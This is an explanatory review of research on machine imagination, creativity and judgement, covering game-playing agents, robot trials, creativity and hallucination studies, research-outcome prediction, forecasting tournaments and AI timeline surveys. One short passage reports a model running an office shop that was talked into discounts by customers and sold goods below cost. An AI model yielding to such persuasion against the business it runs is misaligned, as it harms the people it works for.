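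Astra's notes contained a compact symbolic model of each game, written in shorthand it invented for object positions, controls and planned moves, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When it could also run code, it wrote small simulators. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

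With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines only search, because a player who tried everything would need far more actions than a person. Astra may still have considered many possible rules before acting. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

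The games are also unusually easy to simulate once a player understands them. Their rules are exact and the same action always has the same effect, so a correct model of the rules can simulate 100 steps as reliably as one, because it makes no errors that could build up.

### Cups, dishes and laundry

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Another model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, though Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts.

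If each bracket counted as one attempt, the robot failed about once in 25. It is less reliable at other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists these improvements over an earlier model: from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

These results are good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of imagination. A robot that has practised a movement many times can repeat it without simulating anything, just as the chess networks could choose a good move without calculating future moves.

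Language models that control an unfamiliar robot have to work out more for themselves. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

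Success varied widely around the average from task to task. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, and Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But the models put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laundry may be harder to handle than a piano key because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

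Controlling real robots is harder still. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. Playground, which evaluates robots commercially, also reports that the leading system's odds of beating a fixed rival on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable change.

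新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a failure in another simulated test, RoboColiseum. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Any language model can explain what a pot's handles are for, but this one apparently didn't imagine what would happen if it held the pot some other way.

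### Does imagination need a body?

Some researchers think machines will keep making mistakes like this until they learn through a body. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) recounts the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that infants gradually learn, by acting on the world, that hidden objects still exist. Dreyfus similarly thought that people's bodies and needs help them notice what is relevant.

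*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that machines may need more than video to acquire an infant's understanding of objects. The argument is plausible because a video shows what happened but not what would have happened if someone had pushed harder, which a world model has to predict. Video also leaves out weight, friction and pressure, which people feel directly. The low scores on IntPhys 2 are consistent with the argument.

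The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that language can fill the gap. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he says in an article reposted as *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

Several findings count against a strict version of the argument. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found that five-month-old infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood. This suggests that infants expect hidden objects to persist at a younger age than Piaget thought, when they have handled few objects and don't yet search for hidden ones.

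Touch has also turned out to be less important than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. But they needed examples from people with a lifetime of experience using their hands, who operated the robots by remote control, sometimes hundreds of times per task.

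Brooks's view looks weaker in one respect now that Playground ranks two language models above every system designed specifically for robots. That doesn't prove that training on text was enough, because AI companies may also have trained these models to use robots. Playground suspects they did, since GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its programming ability would predict. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

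A machine seems to need the chance to act and see the results, and a body is only one way to get it. Astra had no body in the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it learned how they worked by pressing buttons and checking its predictions. Simulated robots can practise in much the same way, but how well this works depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the physical world. A wet plate or a crumpled shirt is much harder to reproduce than a game.

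## Are machine-made ideas and stories original?

A story or a business idea has no right answer, so researchers measure originality by calculating how unusual an answer is, or by asking people to rate answers without telling them who or what produced them. Language models often beat the average person on both measures. They do less well when somebody tries the ideas out, or when researchers compare many answers from the same model.

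### Naming unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and calculates how similar each pair is. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity of the pairs)

"Shoes" and "soccer" are fairly similar, while "rosemary" and "prickle" are far apart. People who score well tend to do well on other tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick.

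*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with 100,000 people and models released up to June 2025. GPT-4 and several other models scored above the human average, but the top-scoring half of the people averaged higher than any model. When the team raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, its average rose above 72% of the human scores.

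The same team also measured how widely the ideas in a text ranged. Haikus and film synopses by people scored higher than GPT-4's.

Larger models do only slightly better on the word test. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion weights. A tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of 26,585 people's scores. The gains shrank as models grew, both on this test and when the models wrote film synopses.

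It isn't clear that the test measures creativity in a machine. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it mainly captures novelty, and compares language models with two programs that are plainly not creative, one that picks random words from a dictionary and one that exploits the scoring method. A person's score is informative because it correlates with other creative abilities, but researchers have to show separately that a model's score does too. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), studies that compare people and models on such tests contradict each other, probably because their methods differ.

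### Teams of people and teams of agents

Practical problems are a better test, because an idea has to be useful as well as new. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues gave six problems to 114 human teams and to teams of AI agents. Some problems were real, such as plastic waste. The researchers made others odd, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", so that the models couldn't simply recall an answer. The human teams had up to 12 minutes per problem.

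GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style, in about 100 words, to hide its origin. Five people then rated 341 human ideas and 4,541 ideas from AI teams. The creativity score was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

| | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Score needed to be in the group's top 5% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

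The difference in creativity is very large, at 1.5 standard deviations, and comes almost entirely from novelty. The AI teams also had the best idea, which scored 0.77 against 0.48, but they had 13 times as many chances to produce it. They were still well ahead in the top 5%, which is a fairer comparison.

Teamwork wasn't the main reason for the lead, since single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, but discussion did help GPT-4.1. In one productive conversation about plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. A conversation that kept refining one idea ended with a score of only 0.090.

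The people were volunteers from university mailing lists and a research participation scheme, and more than half were students. The study therefore shows that models from 2025 could outdo educated non-specialists in a short session, but not that they could outdo a waste engineer who had spent ten years working on plastic.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a language model's ideas for new studies with those of specialists. More than 100 researchers in language technology either wrote ideas or rated them without knowing their source. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84. To produce the model's ideas, a program generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026), so the novelty came from both search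 and selection.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average change in each rating:

| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
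| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', rating them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards, the two sets of ideas scored roughly the same. The model's scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

This weakens any result that depends on people judging ideas they have read but not tried, including the result for AI teams. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because the ideas came from a 2024 model that couldn't run experiments and revise its proposals.

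### Imagination and hallucination

An idea that sounds good but doesn't work resembles a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Some researchers think imagination and hallucination have the same source. If so, a more imaginative model would have to be less reliable.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Whiteboard to score imagination and hallucination in the same answer. A model gets credit for imagination if it invents something the task allows, such as a repair that uses only the tools available. Inventing a programming command that doesn't exist counts as hallucination.

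Researchers gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and looked for links between seven kinds of imagination and nine kinds of hallucination. With three ways of scoring, there were 189 possible links. Only 23 passed all the statistical checks, and in 22 of those, more imagination went with less hallucination. For example, models that drew good analogies were much less likely to carry over features that didn't apply.

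Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, because novelty gets full credit only if it passes a check for support. Tang and colleagues tried to correct for such overlaps, but the overall correlation was −0.41 in the automatic scores and only −0.14 in human ratings, so the link is probably real but weak.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*. They identified the components of two small models that contributed most to surprising stories. When they replaced the outputs of some of these components with their average values, the models answered more trivia questions correctly. Doing the same to 200 randomly chosen components rarely improved their accuracy as much.

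They also compared a model's internal activity when it wrote an unconventional story with its activity when it wrote an ordinary one. Adding the difference to the model's activity made its stories more surprising and its trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The difference in activity between wrong and right trivia answers had a similar direction, scoring 0.74 in one model and 0.69 in the other on a scale where 1 means identical.

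The two findings are compatible. Whiteboard mostly compares different models, and a capable model can be better than a weak one at both inventing and keeping to the facts. Glazer and colleagues pushed a single model towards invention without improving its judgement of when invention was appropriate. A novelist can give factual evidence in court without losing any imagination, as long as she knows which situation calls for it. The experiments suggest that the two small models distinguish poorly between such situations, but they don't show that every model must.

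### A thousand answers from one model

All these studies score answers one at a time, which can hide how similar the answers are to each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

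*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found serious weaknesses in this study. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Even so, its pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. And when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

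The word test provides the missing comparison with people, at least for one task. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of theirs. GPT-4 beat the average person partly by repeating good words across its lists.

Suppose a model knows 20 ideas for reducing plastic waste, each scoring 7 out of 10, while people choose at random from 2,000 ideas with an average score of 5. Each of the model's ideas is better than the average human idea. But if we collect 1,000 answers from the model and 1,000 from people, the model will supply at most 20 different ideas and the people about 787. If one human idea in 50 scores 9 or more, the people will have supplied about 16 ideas better than any of the model's.

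Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a machine to generate 4,000 rough research ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Generating more soon stopped helping because most new ideas repeated earlier ones.

People who use the models for ideas also write more similar stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more novel and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers improved most. But those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote alone.

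Help from a model can raise people's creativity while they have it but hinder them when they later work alone, according to Tang and colleagues' summary of the results in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024). The paper describes an experiment in which 460 people thought of uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe.

### Why training narrows variety

A model that has only learned to continue text has seen many ways to describe time. Developers then train it towards answers that people prefer, and this makes the favourites much more common. In a standard form of this training, which also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

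new probability ∝ old probability × *e*<sup>rating/*β*</sup>

Here *β* controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose that before this training a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a pickpocket, and raters give the river 7 and the pickpocket 6. If *β* is 0.5, the trained model chooses the river *e*², or about 7.4, times as often as the pickpocket, which is 88% of the time. If *β* is 0.25, it chooses the river 98% of the time. The pickpocket metaphor then almost disappears, even though a reader might hardly notice the difference in quality between the two.

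The formula rates each answer separately, so an answer gets no credit for being different from the others. It also gives each answer a single score, as if everyone had the same taste. If 13 people prefer one poem and 12 prefer another, the first poem will score higher for everybody. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's opinions on each of many answers, and found that the programs developers use to predict ratings did worse where people disagreed.

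Lin therefore regards bland output as a product choice, not a mathematical necessity. The model may still be able to write the rarer answers, and researchers have tried several ways to bring them out:

- Raising the temperature reduced repetition in GPT-4's word lists and improved its scores, but it didn't improve its haikus. Very high settings tend to produce nonsense.
- A sampling method called min-p, which adjusts how many unlikely words a model may choose from, helped little. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.
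- Better instructions worked more reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the measured variety through prompting alone. Telling GPT-4 to choose words with varied origins also raised its score on the word test.
- Giving agents different personalities made no difference to the overall creativity of the AI teams, though their ideas became more useful and less novel.
- Developers can reward variety directly. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, studied a version of Llama, an open model, whose training had rewarded novelty, surprise and diversity as well as quality.

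The narrowness of current models is therefore at least partly reversible. But more variety also brings more bad ideas, so it is most useful when a checker or a good judge can pick out the best ideas.

### Does creativity depend on the process?

Some philosophers would say that none of these experiments tests real creativity, because they examine only what the machine produced. Berys Gaut gives the example of someone who knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The person wasn't being creative, so Gaut concludes that creativity requires an intention. Many who agree with him doubt that an AI system can have one.

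Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on the product, which must be new, surprising and valuable. They think AI agents already have this, except for the transformational kind that changes the rules of a field. Ontological creativity depends on the process and the creator. They find that agents fall short here because agents have no interest of their own in a task, their weights don't change with experience, and they don't act on intentions.

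There is a little evidence about the creative process. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared brain scans of people thinking of unusual uses for objects with the internal activity of language models given the same task. The activity of larger models more closely resembled that of a brain network associated with creative thought. But the resemblance weakened once the models began to write their answers, and it doesn't show that a model has intentions.

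In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that creativity doesn't require conscious intention. They see it as an ability to keep producing new and valuable things in a way that isn't random. In their view, someone who makes a picture by accidentally spilling paint isn't creative, because the picture was a fluke and the person couldn't do it again. Intention is good evidence of creativity in a person, but not the only evidence. If a sealed box kept producing masterpieces, they would call it creative without knowing what was inside.

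This account handles the spilled paint better than judging a single product, and it does so without settling whether machines are conscious. It also makes sameness a real objection to machine creativity. Pearson and colleagues wouldn't call a machine creative if it kept producing the same thing, so a model that compares time to a river four times out of five is less creative than its best answer suggests.

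A forecast of capability depends on what a machine can produce repeatedly. An AI system could find a new antibiotic in 2050 without wanting to. The process matters only where it limits the results. An agent with no interests of its own may need people to give it problems, and one that can't learn from experience may fail to build on its own discoveries. Either limitation would slow the agent down, and researchers can measure both without deciding whether it is truly creative.

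## Can machines judge well when answers cannot be checked quickly?

Most of the evidence for machine intuition comes from fields where a program soon learns whether it was right. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgement, so they expected to disagree. They found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and they concluded that it deserves trust only under two conditions:

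- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that indicate what will happen.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

| Field | Does it contain useful cues? | Can people learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, and the rules never change | Yes, masters practise for about 10,000 hours and every game has a result |
| Firefighting | Yes, mostly | Yes for ordinary fires, but not for rare ones, such as a skyscraper fire with unexpected structural damage |
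| Picking stocks | Hardly any that the price doesn't already reflect | No, results come quickly but mostly reflect chance |
| Long-range politics | Hardly any | No, results take years and are hard to interpret |

Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. This works because fires behave in similar ways and a commander soon sees the result. Political experts lack these advantages, and in 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, because chance events can change history in ways nobody can predict. For example, the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

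Feedback can also be quick but misleading. One early 20th-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands and was giving patients the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings that teach wrong intuitions "wicked environments".

### Do the conditions apply to machines?

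No learner can find a pattern that doesn't exist, but many patterns are only weak, and machines are better than people at using those. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas were still often wrong, but they picked up weak cues and used them the same way every time.

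If a cue points to the right outcome 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 cases to tell it from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. A professional who sees 50 cases a year would need 50 years to see that many, but a program can learn from the records of a thousand professionals.

A machine can therefore learn from the experience of others, but it can't make outcomes arrive sooner. If the result of a decision takes ten years to become clear, a machine in 2050 can learn only from decisions that people or machines made by 2040, and the world may have changed since. It also can't quickly repeat the training cycle that made AlphaGo Zero strong, because five rounds would take 50 years.

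### Predicting the results of experiments

Research is a good place to test judgement, because scientists have to choose experiments before they know the results. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test in which language models and neuroscientists chose between two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real finding and one with it altered. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%. An abstract may contain clues, though, because whoever wrote it already knew the result.

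Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) asked language models which of two competing methods from AI papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time. After it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a program that looked up related papers, it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

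On 45 pairs about language technology, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five specialists. That is 29 pairs against 22, so luck could explain part of the lead. Each specialist also spent only about nine minutes on a pair. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, whose results the system couldn't have read, it was right 63.6% of the time.

This is close to intuition in the strict sense, because the system learned from outcomes alone and gave no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48%. They suspect the reasoning it learned from was often unsound, because the model had written that reasoning when it could barely do the task.

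Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model that chose the better of two research ideas 77.1% of the time when it gave no reasons and about 71% when it did. GPT-5, without this training, was right 61.1% of the time. But Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to judge.

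By October 2026, general-purpose models could do something similar without special training. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging its predictions with the first. They asked five models to predict how much each idea would change the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49).

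Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain over an average idea that choosing the best one would bring. That would help a laboratory a lot if it could run only one experiment. The 82% may be a little high, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which could make the direction easier to guess. However, all the ideas were meant to be plausible, and many had the opposite of their intended effect.

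Machine-learning experiments are quick, and models have been trained on reports of many of them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about the natural sciences with 405 questions based on recent experiments. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at telling which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time in either case. A laboratory could rely on the experts' confident predictions and run experiments for the rest, but it couldn't tell which of the models' predictions to use. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

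### Measuring research taste

Research taste also includes coming up with an idea worth testing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new research. It compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in 2026, using how similar those papers were to each other as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the work they cited and 18% in their ideas. Their proposals matched the problems and motivations in people's papers far more often than the methods. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

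Similarity to human work is a questionable measure of taste, since an idea as unexpected as AlphaGo's move 37 would score badly. People could also read each other's new papers during 2026, which the agents couldn't do. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts rate the agents' proposals and the human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals lower than the papers, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper.

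This suggests that the unusual proposals were mostly weak, not ahead of their time. But the experts were judging ideas they hadn't tried, and earlier experiments found that such ratings can change a lot once somebody tries them. The models also included small, inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Other researchers try to teach taste directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training one model to predict which of two papers will receive more citations. Its predictions are then used to reward a second model that proposes ideas. Citations provide plenty of feedback, but they take years to accumulate and partly reflect fashion. A model that learns from them may become good at predicting what will be popular.

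*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives models a project with two plausible next steps and records which one they choose. This method can describe a model's taste, but it doesn't show whether that taste is good.

### Forecasting world events

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. ForecastBench uses the Brier score to compare them with AI systems. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

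In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute later projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up in November 2026.

It seems to have happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and so need more judgement than extending a data series. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had still called these questions the superforecasters' greatest strength. The July comparison isn't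 exact, though, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust for the different questions.

Another problem is that the systems could see the market price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that as of August no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the market questions don't clearly show good independent judgement by either group.

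Tournaments provide a more direct comparison because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots did not make up for including weaker ones.

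Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, also suggest that human and AI forecasters are close. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with one of the AI forecasting companies.

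Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI systems should match the best people and stop there. But systems that would later overtake people would also match them first, so the 2026 results fit both possibilities.

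Most of these questions have answers within months, so long-range judgement remains largely untested. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One gave it a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three could be right or could share a mistake, and nobody will know which for years.

### Decisions that unfold over months

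To make a decision, people need to know what would happen under each option. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

Even a correct forecast may not help someone make a decision. If a bad economy helps an opposition party win, a forecaster will think a bad economy the following year is more likely if the party wins, even if the party does no harm. A voter wants to know what the party would cause, but history can't be replayed to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows.

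Running a business requires many decisions that affect each other. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. On a revised version in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

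Running a real shop was harder. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts when customers talked it into doing so, and lost money. Current models are far more capable, so these results mainly show which mistakes to look for.

A shopkeeper who raises the price of a drink sees the effect on sales within days, but may not know for years whether opening a second shop was wise. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some parts of a job but not others, and warn that success in the short-term parts can make people overconfident about the rest. Vending-Bench mostly tests the short-term parts of running a business. A machine could practise long-term decisions in a simulator, where a year passes quickly, but real customers and competitors may behave differently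 from simulated ones.

### Tame and wicked problems

Some decisions have no outcome that would settle whether they were right. Marar (2015), in *Are We Thinking More Like Machines That Think?*, contrasts "tame" problems, such as measuring a mountain, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing inequality or choosing a child's school. Tame problems are well defined and have clear solutions. Wicked problems have better and worse answers but no right one, because their causes overlap, each case is different, and facts are hard to separate from values. Hogarth uses "wicked" differently, to describe environments in which a judgement can be wrong but the feedback hides the error.

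Marar thinks wicked problems need human judgement, partly because machines have no preferences of their own. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, makes a related argument against the idea that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning will master intelligence. He compares that idea with the Enlightenment hope of basing politics and law on mathematics.

Kucharski's best example is the Prussian Code of 1794, which had more than 17,000 articles and was an attempt to cover every possible legal situation. It left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to go back to Roman law. Many cases fell outside it, and because judges weren't allowed to rely on earlier decisions, they had to use their own interpretation. He concludes that mathematics can help people reach a goal but can't choose the goal for them.

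The Prussian Code shows that nobody can write enough rules to cover every case, as Turing and Dreyfus also thought. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they can interpret a case that no rule covers, much as the judges did. Kucharski's point about goals is stronger. A machine might predict how each school would affect a child's exam results, friendships and journey time, but those predictions don't determine how much the family should care about each. People can't work that out from predictions either, so they have to choose. A machine that chose for them would need the authority to do so as well as good judgement.

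### How well do people judge without feedback?

A machine that succeeds in mathematics may not judge well elsewhere, but people also often judge badly when feedback is weak, as Tetlock's political experts and the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study did. A machine can therefore match people on such tasks without much intuition, and matching them is only weak evidence that it could match a chess master or an experienced fire commander.

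People set a higher standard in some of these areas. Superforecasters are more accurate than the general public, and the scientists in Sehwag and colleagues' study could tell which of their predictions to trust. Matching these abilities would be a more meaningful achievement for a machine.

A machine that only equals people can still be useful if it is cheaper. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. One of the AI forecasts about colds took five minutes and cost $8.

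## What do the answers imply for machine intelligence by 2050?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for decades, so forecasters get little of the feedback that makes intuition trustworthy. Their dates for machine intelligence vary widely because some disagree about whether machines can match human imagination and intuition, while others are answering different questions.

### What forecasters expect

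The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
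- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore applies only if the system arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%), rising to 50% in the late 2050s. The 40% figure is rough because it combines two group medians. The panel also answered before nearly all the mathematical results of 2026.

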